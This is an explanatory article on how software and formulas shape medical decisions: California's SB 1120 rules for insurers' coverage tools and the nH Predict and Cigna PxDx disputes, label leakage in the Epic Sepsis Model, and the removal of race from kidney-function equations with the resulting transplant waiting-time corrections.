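In a coverage decision, software can pull facts from a patient's notes, check them against the criteria, match a procedure to a diagnosis, or predict how many days of care the patient will need. The predictions have caused the most trouble, because software can base them almost entirely on other patients' stays.

### What the statute asks of the tool and the reviewer

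Under SB 1120, a tool must base its determination, "as applicable", on the patient's medical or other clinical history, the individual circumstances that the requesting provider presents, and other relevant information in the clinical record. The tool may not base it "solely on a group dataset".

The list is a loose input specification because it sets no age limits or quality conditions, so a tool could rely on a therapy note from three weeks ago. The statute's rules for missing information are better. If an insurer cannot decide on time because it lacks information, it must tell the provider and the patient in writing what it requested but did not receive, and when it expects to decide.

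The more natural reading of the list is that group data may contribute to the determination as long as the patient's own information does too. Under that reading, the law sets a minimum for what the tool uses and excludes very little. A lawyer could also read the list as exclusive, which would limit the determination to the patient's own information, but that would make the ban on relying solely on group data redundant.

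The tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other competent professional must decide after "reviewing and considering" the provider's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. Read literally, this requirement covers every determination of medical necessity, including approvals. California's Department of Managed Health Care (DMHC) applies it only to denials, delays and modifications in its letter to the plans it regulates, *Newly Enacted Statutes Impacting Health Plans* (Phillips, 2024). On that reading, software may approve a request without a clinician.

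The tool must also be "open to inspection" by state regulators, but the AI provisions do not require the insurer to keep a copy of what the tool read about each patient. An inspector who examines the tool in June may see a different version from the one used in March.

DMHC gave plans until 21 March 2025 to explain whether, and in what capacity, they or their contractors use such tools. Plans also had to affirm that they would follow each rule and submit their updated policies. Regulators can see from these filings what a plan promises to do, but they would need records from a particular denial to check that it followed the policy. Phillips also exempts certain nonprofit associations' tools from the affirmation on inspection.

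### A request for ten more days

In another invented case, a 58-year-old man with employer insurance is in a rehabilitation facility after a stroke. On day 15, the facility asks the insurer to pay for ten more days. His notes show that pneumonia kept him out of therapy for five days. He now walks ten metres with one person's help, up from two metres a week ago. He lives alone, up a flight of stairs. The insurer's tool compares him with 4,000 earlier stroke patients of similar age, whose stays averaged 16 days, and recommends ending payment after day 16. A doctor at the insurer signs the denial.

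The average is a poor reason to send this man home, though it is useful for planning beds. Suppose the 4,000 stays follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of six days. Then half of the patients stayed longer than 16 days, and about 270 stayed longer than 25. His notes, unlike the average, can show whether he is more like those 270 than the rest, because they record lost therapy time, recent progress and a staircase he cannot yet climb.

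Suppose instead that a therapist wrote on day 13 that the patient climbs stairs alone and has met every goal. The doctor could reasonably deny ten more days on that evidence, even if similar patients stayed 30 days on average.

The insurer could send nearly the same letter in both situations. SB 1120 requires a denial to explain the reasons, describe the criteria and give the clinical grounds, and the provider must also get the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. But "no longer requires daily therapy" would fit either denial. An inspector would need entries like these to tell them apart:

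| Entry in the decision record | Denial resting on the average | Denial resting on the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs read | Age, diagnosis and group average; perhaps the notes too | Therapy notes up to day 15, with read times |
| Tool's output | Expected stay of 16 days | Therapy goals met on day 13 |
| Criterion applied | Stay has reached its expected length | Patient can manage safely at home |
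| What the reviewer opened | A summary with the predicted date | The therapy notes |
| Reviewer's reason | Request exceeds the expected stay | Climbs stairs alone and has met all goals |

If the insurer denies the request, it cannot stop the care on day 16 unless it has notified the treating provider and that provider has agreed to a suitable care plan. The statute requires this for treatment already under way.

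### Reading the notes and giving them weight

The insurer could respond to SB 1120 by feeding the therapy notes into the tool. Suppose the tool then combines two estimates:

recommended days = (1 − *w*) × *G* + *w* × *N*

Here *G* is the group average of 16 days, *N* is the 25-day estimate from the man's own notes, and *w* is the weight given to the notes, between 0 and 1.

| Weight of the notes (*w*) | Recommended stay |
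|---|---|
| 0 | 16.0 days |
| 0.02 | 16.2 days |
| 0.5 | 20.5 days |
| 1 | 25.0 days |

SB 1120 plainly rules out giving the patient's notes a weight of 0, because the tool would then rely on group data alone. A weight of 0.02 is harder to judge because the statute sets no threshold. The tool reads the whole chart, and its access log lists every note, but it still recommends stopping payment after day 16. A regulator could argue that a determination with so little input from the notes is not "based on" them, and I expect most clinicians would agree.

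Even if the weight is 0, an insurer might claim that looking up the group average satisfies the law. The tool has to use the man's age and diagnosis to find the right group, and both are individual information.

Real tools seldom have a single weight that an inspector can look up. An inspector could instead run the tool again with the notes removed or altered to see whether its output changes. The inspector could also compare many decisions. If patients' notes differ widely but coverage nearly always ends on the predicted day, the notes probably have little influence on the tool, the reviewers or both.

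### The dispute over nH Predict

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. Patients and families sued in 2023. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) summarizes their allegation that UnitedHealth and naviHealth used the tool to deny coverage in violation of patients' insurance agreements. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide Medicare benefits.

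The lawsuit followed an investigation by the news outlet STAT. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, STAT claimed that internal documents showed staff had a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. For a projected stay of 16 days, 1% is less than four hours. Therapy notes could hardly have changed anything if managers applied such a target to each patient, though staff could have extended some stays and shortened others if it applied to the average across many patients.

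UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth business that includes naviHealth, told Becker's that the company uses the tool as a guide to inform providers and families about the care a patient may need (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). The spokesperson said that coverage decisions are based on Medicare's criteria and the member's plan, and that the lawsuit has no merit.

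The company could be right about the tool's formal role, but the prediction could still have determined most end dates if managers judged staff by how closely they followed it. Records of how often staff departed from the prediction, and what happened when they did, would be better evidence than either side's description.

Some of those records may now be disclosed. In February 2025 the court dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue, according to Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over what ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* calls an expansive set of documents. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*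 reports that the company got an extension to 29 April, partly because some records went back nearly nine years.

The case was still in pre-trial in August 2026. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to disclose expert declarations supporting a class action (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), filed on 17 August, objected to UnitedHealth adding a late "filed-rate" defence, which generally bars customers from challenging prices filed with a regulator. The court may never decide how much weight the tool gave to patients' notes, because the surviving claims are about whether UnitedHealth kept its contractual promises.

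SB 1120 would not settle the matter either. Phillips notes that the new California laws do not apply to Medicare Advantage plans unless the letter indicates otherwise, and the letter's entry on SB 1120 does not mention these plans.

### Federal rules for Medicare

A federal rule requires these plans to judge medical necessity from the individual patient's circumstances. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, issued guidance on AI in February 2024. The law firm Reed Smith summarizes it as allowing AI to assist with coverage decisions as long as human professionals are involved. Under both the rule and SB 1120, a plan can have the patient's circumstances on file and still give them almost no weight in its decision.

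Appeals offer some evidence of the quality of first decisions. A letter from Rep. DelBene's office (2026) cites a federal inspector general's finding that 95% of denied requests for post-acute care in Medicare Advantage, which includes rehabilitation after a hospital stay, were overturned on appeal. That figure can't be generalized to all denials, because many patients never appeal and those with strong cases are more likely to. It also doesn't explain why the first decisions were overturned. The facility may have sent better notes with the appeal, or the decisive notes may already have been in the file. A record of the inputs to the first denial would distinguish between these explanations.

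In January 2026 CMS extended AI-assisted prior authorization to traditional Medicare, which the government runs. The pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, covers selected services, including spinal steroid injections for pain, in six states. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* explains that six technology companies use AI to check providers' documents against Medicare's rules, and that a licensed clinician must make the final determination. Critics told TechTarget that automation bias and heavy workloads make the clinician's review a weak safeguard.

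The first published results cover January to June. Neprash and Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country, before and after the pilot's launch. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to their earlier level, and the other targeted services by 19.5%. Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The totals would fall in the same way whether reviewers read every note carefully, reviewers ignored the notes, or doctors stopped requesting the services.

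*New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained by suing the government. In the first three months, two of the companies in the experiment denied over 20,000 requests, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved, according to EFF. Low quality scores reduce a company's payment by only 5–10%. A high denial rate alone doesn't prove that the denials were wrong, because CMS chose the services in the experiment for their risk of waste and fraud. To judge the denials, an auditor would need a sample of denied requests with the documents each company had at the time.

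### Signing without reading

SB 1120 relies heavily on the professional who signs the denial, and a lawsuit against the insurer Cigna illustrates how that can fail. The *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that Cigna's doctors used software called PxDx to deny over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022 without opening patients' files, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

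Hilton's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that a judge ruled partly for Cigna in 2025. It also reports Cigna's reply that PxDx is not AI and runs only after treatment. Neither of these points would exempt a tool from SB 1120 today, because the law covers any software tool used to judge medical necessity, including in reviews after treatment.

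An access log is more useful for checking a doctor's review than for judging a tool, because a doctor who never opened the notes in a file cannot have considered them. But a doctor can also leave a file open for five minutes without reading it. Asking reviewers for a reason that cites a specific fact from the notes would help, as long as the software doesn't draft it. An insurer could also mix in test requests whose notes plainly contradict the tool's proposal and count how many the reviewers catch.

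California fined Cigna $500,000 in September 2025 for a similar failure, according to Becker's *12 payers recently fined by states*. Cigna had denied claims as not medically necessary without a physician exercising clinical judgment. Becker's does not connect the fine to PxDx or SB 1120. The state also fined Blue Shield $800,000, but for its handling of members' complaints, according to DMHC's *California fines Blue Shield of California $800,000 for delaying resolution* (2026).

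No public fine or audit so far appears to be based on SB 1120's AI provisions. The statute does require DMHC to check compliance during its periodic on-site surveys of each plan, and it allows a penalty for each failure.

A bill in the California Legislature's 2025–2026 session would require the state to publish monthly counts of the denied claims that each plan had processed or reviewed with AI at any point. The counts could help inspectors choose which plans to examine first. But a plan that uses AI software to open every chart would report all of its denials, whether the software had decided the claims or only sorted incoming documents.

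## Sepsis alerts that read clinicians' own suspicions

An insurer's software can give a patient's notes too little weight, but hospital software that warns of sepsis has given too much weight to one kind of chart entry, the orders clinicians write once they suspect sepsis themselves. Those orders were accurate, up to date and available to the software, but they made its alerts look much better in tests than at the bedside.

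Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States, according to Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. Patients who get antibiotics and fluids promptly are less likely to die. But early signs such as fever and a fast pulse also appear in many patients who are just recovering from surgery. Many hospitals therefore run software that scores every patient's risk of sepsis around the clock. Epic Systems, a maker of EHR software, released one of the most widely installed, the Epic Sepsis Model, in 2018.

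### How an order becomes an alert

Epic built the first version from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. It was a logistic regression, which gives each input a weight, adds the weighted inputs to a total *L*, and converts the total into a probability:

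probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−*L*)).

Epic's score runs from 0 to 100, and the model recalculates it every 15 or 20 minutes. Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, chose to alert staff at a score of 6, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested. The model's inputs included antibiotics.

In an invented example, a much simpler model monitors a man two days out from bowel surgery. Its score is the probability times 100. At 22:00 the readings in his chart are normal, *L* is −4 and his score is 2. By 23:00 the chart shows a fever, a fast pulse and a high white-cell count, which together add 1 to *L* and raise the score to 5. A doctor examines him at 23:10 and suspects an infection. She orders blood cultures, which test for bacteria in the blood, at 23:15 and antibiotics at 23:40. The antibiotic order adds another 1.5 to *L*. At midnight the score reaches 18, and the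 doctor receives an alert that her patient may have sepsis.

A model can learn to use clinicians' suspicions without being designed to. In training, the software compares past patients who had sepsis with those who did not, and an antibiotic order separates the two groups well because doctors are fairly good at spotting sepsis. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* quotes Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist at Michigan, who suspects that some of the Epic model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion". Researchers call this label leakage, meaning that information about the label (the answer the model is supposed to predict) has got into the inputs.

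### Counting only the scores that came in time

Evaluations of such models usually report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 9 and 4, and three without it score 2, 3 and 5. The patient with sepsis has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

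A patient receives dozens of scores during a stay, and evaluators commonly keep only the highest. The result depends on when they stop including scores. The highest score for the man in the example is 18 if they include scores until midnight, but 5 if they stop when the doctor orders cultures.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the first version on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUROC was 0.63. Epic had reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. That review pooled three outside studies and got 0.65. Part of the gap comes from how Epic and the outside researchers decided who had sepsis and when it began. The University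 of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that a co-author of the 2021 study calls Epic's reliance on billing codes alone imprecise.

At a threshold of 6, the model would have flagged 6,971 stays, 18% of the total. It caught 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis and missed 1,709. Clinicians had given timely antibiotics to 660 of those 843, which leaves 183 patients whom an alert might have helped, or about one for every 38 flagged stays. The alerts could not have prompted treatment of the 660, because the study excluded stays in which an alert could have reached staff, as Kamran and colleagues point out.

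Three years later, Kamran and colleagues measured directly how much the model depended on clinicians having acted first. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital system, from October 2018 to December 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. As signs that a clinician suspected sepsis, they took orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when organs get too little oxygen. At least one such order preceded the formal criteria for sepsis in 84.8% of the sepsis cases. The researchers then calculated the model's results with three different stopping points:

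| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the criteria or the first order, whichever came earlier | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, which is the relevant one for early warning, about 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, the same share as among all patients. An alert before the first order therefore gave no information about the patient's risk.

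A less damning explanation for part of the fall is that a chart contains less information early in a stay. The median number of laboratory and medication orders was 22 at the first sign of suspicion, compared with 79 when patients met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. That is a drop of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for the Epic model, which suggests, very roughly, that more than half of the Epic model's loss came from having to predict earlier and much of the rest from its reliance on clinicians' orders.

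The AUROC also varied with the type of order at which the researchers stopped counting. It was 0.53 for blood cultures and 0.61 for fluids. A culture order usually means that someone strongly suspects an infection. The figure for fluids is less informative, because only 29% of sepsis cases had a fluid order, and it typically came a few minutes after the patient met the criteria.

### What Epic changed in 2022

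Epic released a second version in 2022. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* cites company documents showing that Epic had started recommending training the model on a hospital's own data before using it. The new version combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. It uses 66 inputs, chosen from 900 candidates.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) write that the first version probably performed poorly partly because it used antibiotics as an input, and that the revision addressed earlier concerns about method. They followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems after the new version went live. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland. When they counted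 only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, it changed little, ranging from 0.80 to 0.90. Correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the site.

This large improvement is good evidence that the new version doesn't just repeat those three orders. But clinicians leave other traces of their suspicion. A worried nurse may take a patient's blood pressure every half hour, and a doctor may order a chest X-ray before deciding whether to order cultures.

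The definition of sepsis also depends on clinicians' actions. Epic says in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* that it moved to Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition. Researchers who apply Sepsis-3 to hospital records look for organ dysfunction around the time of a suspected infection, which they identify by a culture order together with antibiotics. A patient with sepsis whom nobody tested or treated therefore counts as not having sepsis. And if an alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics for someone whose kidneys are failing for another reason, that patient now meets the definition and the alert counts as correct.

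Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this loop may have inflated their results. A large effect is less likely because they found no significant rise in sepsis rates after the switch, and all four systems had already used alerts from the old version. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, avoided the loop because their model ran silently in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston, so nobody saw its scores. They got an AUROC of 0.86 over 31,951 stays, but they did not stop counting at the clinicians' first order. The cleanest test would combine a silent model with that earlier cut-off, which neither study did.

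Tuttle and colleagues also question keeping one score per stay, since clinicians receive alerts one at a time. They went through each stay hour by hour, took the highest score of the previous two hours, and checked whether sepsis began within the next eight. The AUROC dropped to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. When they simulated muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each alarm, as many hospitals do, it dropped to 0.53 because early false alarms silenced later correct ones. A similar analysis by Wong, Currey and colleagues found a higher AUROC, 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours, perhaps because their four health systems had all adapted the model to their own patients and Tufts had not. Even so, staff would have had 21 to 35 alerts to handle for each case. Tuttle and colleagues also summarize other evaluations, including one by Currey and Tarabichi (2025)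 that covered 35,076 emergency department visits and found an AUROC of 0.90 per visit.

An alert can also come before the official onset of sepsis and still be late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real sepsis cases and chose when to start antibiotics. On average, they would have started 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. Clinicians reading case histories for a survey may suspect sepsis sooner than a doctor caring for twenty patients, so the true gap is probably smaller.

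As of August 2025, Epic counted 95 organizations with 731 hospitals using the new version, and more than 100 organizations still using the original.

### Diagnoses that coders add after discharge

An antibiotic order already exists when the model reads it, but a model can also learn from entries that would not yet exist at the time of prediction. These are usually diagnosis codes, standard disease labels that hospitals use mainly for billing. Coders typically assign them after the patient has left, and the codes have no timestamps of their own, as *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* explains.

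Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, reviewed 100 prediction studies based on the Boston research databases MIMIC-III or MIMIC-IV, starting with those cited most per year. Of these, 92 predicted an event during the same hospital stay, and 37 of the 92 (40.2%) used that stay's diagnosis codes as inputs. The documentation of both databases warns against this.

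To show the effect, Ramadan and colleagues trained models to predict death in hospital from the codes alone. The best model had an AUROC of 0.976, higher than published models with access to much more of the record. The strongest predictors included codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. One model also relied on a code for a scratched cornea, possibly because clinicians record such minor problems only when a patient is otherwise doing well. The review covers only the MIMIC databases, so the share among hospitals' private models could differ.

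Inputs that seem more harmless can also leak the outcome. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) reports an audit of a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from the first 48 hours of data. An earlier version had included the total length of the stay, which nobody knows until the patient leaves. The researchers removed it, excluded the diagnosis codes and replaced all their results. Even the time since admission can leak the outcome, according to *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*. If developers end the records of patients with sepsis at onset but keep the full stay for everyone else, a model can learn that long records belong to people without sepsis.

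### What the specification has to state

For each input, a developer needs to record the earliest time it is available to the system. Ramadan and colleagues advise using the time the data was entered, since other timestamps can mislead. Even a "present on admission" flag may be useless at admission, because coders add it after assigning the codes. Ramadan and colleagues also want every published model to include a short statement of where each type of input comes from and when it becomes available.

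That rule would exclude the diagnosis codes but allow the antibiotic order, which the chart stores within seconds. The specification must therefore also state whether an input records a finding about the patient or an action by a clinician. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a test from its result, because a non-routine order expresses a clinician's decision while the result describes the patient. A doctor who orders a blood test at three in the morning is usually worried about something. In an example the paper cites, patients with a normal white-cell count from an unusual hour had lower three-year survival, on average, than patients with an abnormal count.

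A result can thus be a finding and still give away the suspicion behind it. For a score meant to warn clinicians before they suspect sepsis, part of a specification could read:

| Input | Earliest moment the system can know it | What it records | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, pulse, blood pressure | When staff save the reading | Finding | Yes, if routine |
| Number of readings per hour | When staff save the reading | Action | No |
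| Routine blood count | When the laboratory files the result | Finding | Yes |
| Lactate | When the laboratory files the result | Finding that follows an action | No |
| Order for cultures or antibiotics | When the clinician signs the order | Action | No |
| Diagnosis code for the current stay | After discharge | Clinicians' judgement | No |

Applied to the man with the bowel surgery, these rules give the following six hours, with a score on every hour from 21:00:

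| Score at | New inputs allowed | Kept out, and why |
|---|---|---|
| 21:00 | Temperature 37.2 °C and pulse 84, saved at 20:10 | White-cell count from a routine sample drawn at 20:50: no result yet |
| 22:00 | None | Temperature 38.4 °C and pulse 110, measured at 21:50: the nurse has not saved them |
| 23:00 | The 21:50 readings, saved at 22:15; high white-cell count, filed at 22:40 | Nothing |
| 00:00 | None | Orders for cultures and lactate (23:15) and antibiotics (23:40): clinician's actions |
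| 01:00 | Low blood pressure from a routine check, saved at 00:35 | High lactate, filed at 00:20: exists only because the doctor suspected sepsis |
| 02:00 | None | Culture result, due in a day or more; diagnosis code, due after discharge |

The 23:00 score was the last one from which the doctor could have learned anything new, and it came ten minutes before she examined him. If the nurse had saved the 21:50 readings immediately, the 22:00 score would have included the fever. In a case like this, entering vital signs faster might gain more time than using a better model.

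To remove the antibiotic order from the model, the developer has to retrain it so that the fever and pulse are weighted without the order. If the order were only deleted from the finished simple model, the score would have stayed at its 23:00 value of 5, below the threshold of 6, until the blood pressure dropped. Retraining doesn't guarantee a useful model, since the comparison model without orders had an AUROC of 0.51.

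For the second version of its model, Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, because those scores vary too much. The rule is sensible, but at Michigan, 30.1% of the patients with sepsis met the sepsis criteria within that first hour without a blood count, so they had no reliable score beforehand.

The decision record for each alert should include the time of the first order for cultures, lactate or antibiotics, even though the model isn't allowed to use it. A hospital could then count how many of its alerts came before clinicians acted, and an auditor could rerun some of them with clinicians' judgements hidden.

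### Tasks for which a clinician's suspicion is a good input

Excluding these orders discards some of the best information available. A doctor may notice grey skin, confusion or a change since the morning, and the chart may contain no trace of this except the tests she orders. To measure how much such traces reveal, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues trained models on 42.9 million admissions to 973 US hospitals. The models used demographics, admission details and the first day's charges, which list what staff did for the patient but contain no test results. The AUROC for death in hospital was 0.89, compared with 0.95 for a published model that used the full record.

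That would be good enough for many purposes. A manager who wants to know how many intensive-care beds the hospital will need tomorrow doesn't care whether the forecast is based on patients' blood pressure or doctors' suspicions.

Orders are also the right input for checking that treatment follows suspicion. If a doctor orders cultures at 23:15 and the patient has no antibiotics by 02:00, a message to the pharmacist could help, although it wouldn't help the doctor with the diagnosis. A model that gives little early warning may still be useful in this way. Epic's director of nursing said in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that MetroHealth's emergency department gave antibiotics almost an hour faster with the first version, and that its patients lived longer. Kamran and colleagues cite another evaluation that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.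 An AUROC calculated from predictions made before the first order can't show which finding is right, because it leaves out the hours between suspicion and treatment.

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest running two models side by side, one that learns from clinicians' actions and one that analyzes the images or measurements directly. If a doctor's orders after a lung scan imply low risk but the image model predicts high risk, either the doctor has overlooked something or the model is wrong about the scan, and someone should review it again.

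A single model that mixes the two kinds of input can mislead the doctor. Suppose she orders a test for a dangerous condition and rules the condition out when the result is normal, but the model still rates the patient as high risk because she ordered the test. If she takes that rating for independent evidence and orders more tests, the new orders may raise the rating again.

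## Race as an input to kidney-function estimates

For more than a decade, many US laboratories raised the result of a common kidney-function test for patients recorded as Black. This made their kidneys look healthier than they were and put some of them later in the queue for a transplant.

The estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) is a test that estimates how much blood the kidneys filter each minute. It uses a simple formula rather than AI, but US rules on decision tools cover both.

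### How a factor of 1.159 delayed a transplant

Measuring kidney filtration directly takes hours because staff have to inject a substance and track how quickly the kidneys clear it. Laboratories therefore usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood as the kidneys fail. People with more muscle make more creatinine, so the equations also use age and sex. Two widely used equations included race as well, according to *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms*, which describes the Veterans Health Administration's work on such formulas.

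One of them was the 2009 CKD-EPI equation, named after the research group that developed it. For a woman with raised creatinine, in milligrams per decilitre, it is

eGFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.7)^(−1.209) × 0.993^(age) × 1.018,

and the laboratory multiplies the result by 1.159 if her record lists her as Black. In the data behind the equation, Black participants had higher filtration on average than other participants with the same creatinine, age and sex. Some researchers attributed this to greater muscle mass, which others disputed.

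Suppose a 57-year-old woman has a creatinine of 2.8. The equation gives an eGFR of 18.0 without the race factor and 20.9 with it. In the United States, a patient who isn't yet on dialysis can start accruing waiting time for a kidney once her eGFR is 20 or less. She therefore qualifies if her record lists her as white but does not yet qualify if it lists her as Black.

The race factor in effect lowered the eGFR threshold for Black patients from 20 to 17.3 (20 divided by 1.159). A patient whose eGFR falls by 1.6 a year would take another 1.7 years to drop from 20 to 17.3. In *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021) examined this delay in 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease and found that their estimates fell below 20 sooner without the race factor. They also found that the common estimates matched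 directly measured kidney function poorly, so neither version could show precisely when a patient's kidney function had fallen to that level.

In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force on the use of race, and a new CKD-EPI equation without it followed in September 2021. The developers fitted the other weights again instead of just deleting the factor. For the same woman, the new equation is

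eGFR = 142 × (creatinine / 0.7)^(−1.200) × 0.9938^(age) × 1.012,

which gives 19.1 whatever her race:

| Equation | Recorded as Black | Recorded as another race |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 20.9 (cannot accrue time) | 18.0 (can accrue time) |
| 2021 | 19.1 (can accrue time) | 19.1 (can accrue time) |

The 2021 equation raises the estimate slightly for everyone else. For a white woman of the same age with a creatinine of 2.65, her estimate rises from 19.2 under the 2009 equation to 20.4, so she now has to wait a little longer to qualify.

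### Correcting the queue from old laboratory reports

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the US system for allocating donor organs, banned race-based eGFR calculations for its purposes in July 2022. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* points out that the ban did not help patients already on the waiting list. They kept the later starting dates that the old equation had given them.

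A second policy dealt with those dates. From 5 January 2023, every kidney transplant centre had one year to tell its patients about the policy, check its whole waiting list and request corrections for everyone eligible. Each centre also had to attest that it had done this (OPTN, 2024). Centres have had to keep checking newly registered patients since then, according to *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*, a briefing for the network's board (Poff, 2025).

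To correct a date, a centre needs evidence that an earlier eGFR was above 20 with the race factor and would have been 20 or less without it. The Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance (2023), which publishes guidance for transplant centres, describes two ways to show this. Some laboratories had printed separate results for Black patients and for everyone else on each report, and a report with both could be enough. Otherwise, the centre could take a report with the race-based result and recalculate it without the race factor.

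Recalculating an old eGFR depends on having the original inputs. The Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance offers patients a sample letter requesting a report with both the creatinine value and the race-based eGFR. With the creatinine value, the patient's age and sex, and the date of the sample, a centre can run the new equation on a blood test from 2015. If the laboratory saved only the eGFR, the centre could try dividing by the race factor, but it would need to know which equation the laboratory had used. The older of the two common equations had a factor of 1.212, so an unlabelled result of 23.5 would become 19.4 if it came from that equation and 20.3 if it came from the other.

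The two routes can also give different results. For the woman with a creatinine of 2.65, an old report would show a "non-Black" result of 19.2, but the centre would get 20.4 if it recalculated with the 2021 equation. A Black patient with those values might get an earlier date from one document than from the other.

The necessary report could predate the patient's first visit to the transplant centre, so the Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance's *Transplant Quality Corner* (2023) reminds centres that had never used a race-based equation themselves to look for results from before the referral. One patient, Evans, said in a video that Good Morning America reported on that the correction moved the start of her waiting time from April 2019 to 2015.

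Khazanchi and colleagues found that 21,119 patients had received a correction by June 2025, according to HealthDay's (2026) summary of their study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. The median gain was 1.7 years. The gains totaled 51,061 years, or about 2.4 years per patient on average, which is well above the median because some patients gained far more time than most. During the study, 7,484 of these patients received a kidney (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

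Khazanchi and colleagues also compared transplant rates before and after the policy, allowing for the earlier trend. The policy was associated with an increase of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings among Black patients. The change for everyone else was 0.6 and not statistically significant. Rates then declined equally in both groups.

In a commentary on the study, L. Ebony Boulware of Wake Forest University took this as a sign that the policy had not harmed patients of other races. The result is encouraging, but when two patients want the same kidney, an earlier date for one moves the other back in relative terms. The rise in the overall transplant rate during the study may have hidden small losses.

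### Patients without the right report

Even a patient whom the old equation had clearly delayed could miss out on a correction if nobody could find the laboratory report. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed what happened to the 274 Black patients at one transplant centre whom it counted as eligible for a correction:

| Outcome by April 2024 | Patients |
|---|---|
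| Waiting time corrected | 109 |
| Required laboratory records unavailable | 104 |
| Removed from the waiting list | 26 |
| Already transplanted | 26 |
| Died | 9 |

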